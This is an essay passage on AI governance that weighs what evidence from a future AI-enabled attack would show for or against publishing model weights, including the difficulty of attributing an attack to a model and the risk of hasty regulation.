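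The strongest evidence against open weights would be an attack by people who used a private copy of a model after closed providers had refused or banned them. If investigators also found that the attackers had failed with the tools available before the release, it would be hard to deny that the release contributed. A weaker case seems more likely, in which the attackers used an open model because it was cheap but could have done the same with Claude or ChatGPT. The Government Accountability Office's results make it plausible that bomb plotters could use closed models instead, but this is less plausible for requests that closed models reliably refuse.

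A catastrophe carried out with a closed model would disprove the claim that closed weights are sufficient for safety. It would not follow that companies might as well publish everything, because controls that fail once may have stopped other attacks. To judge whether closing weights helps, researchers would have to compare how often catastrophes happen with open and closed models, adjusting for the models' capabilities and number of users. Even with three catastrophes, that comparison would be mostly guesswork.

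People have already used a smaller event, the July break-in at Hugging Face, to argue for open weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the published accounts don't show that ordinary access to a hosted model caused the intrusion, or that releasing the weights would have prevented it.

Breaking Defense warns that a major AI-enabled attack could bring sudden, heavy-handed rules, including restrictions on distributing models. Politicians would probably write those rules within weeks, but investigators might need months to establish which model the attackers used and whether they ran it themselves.
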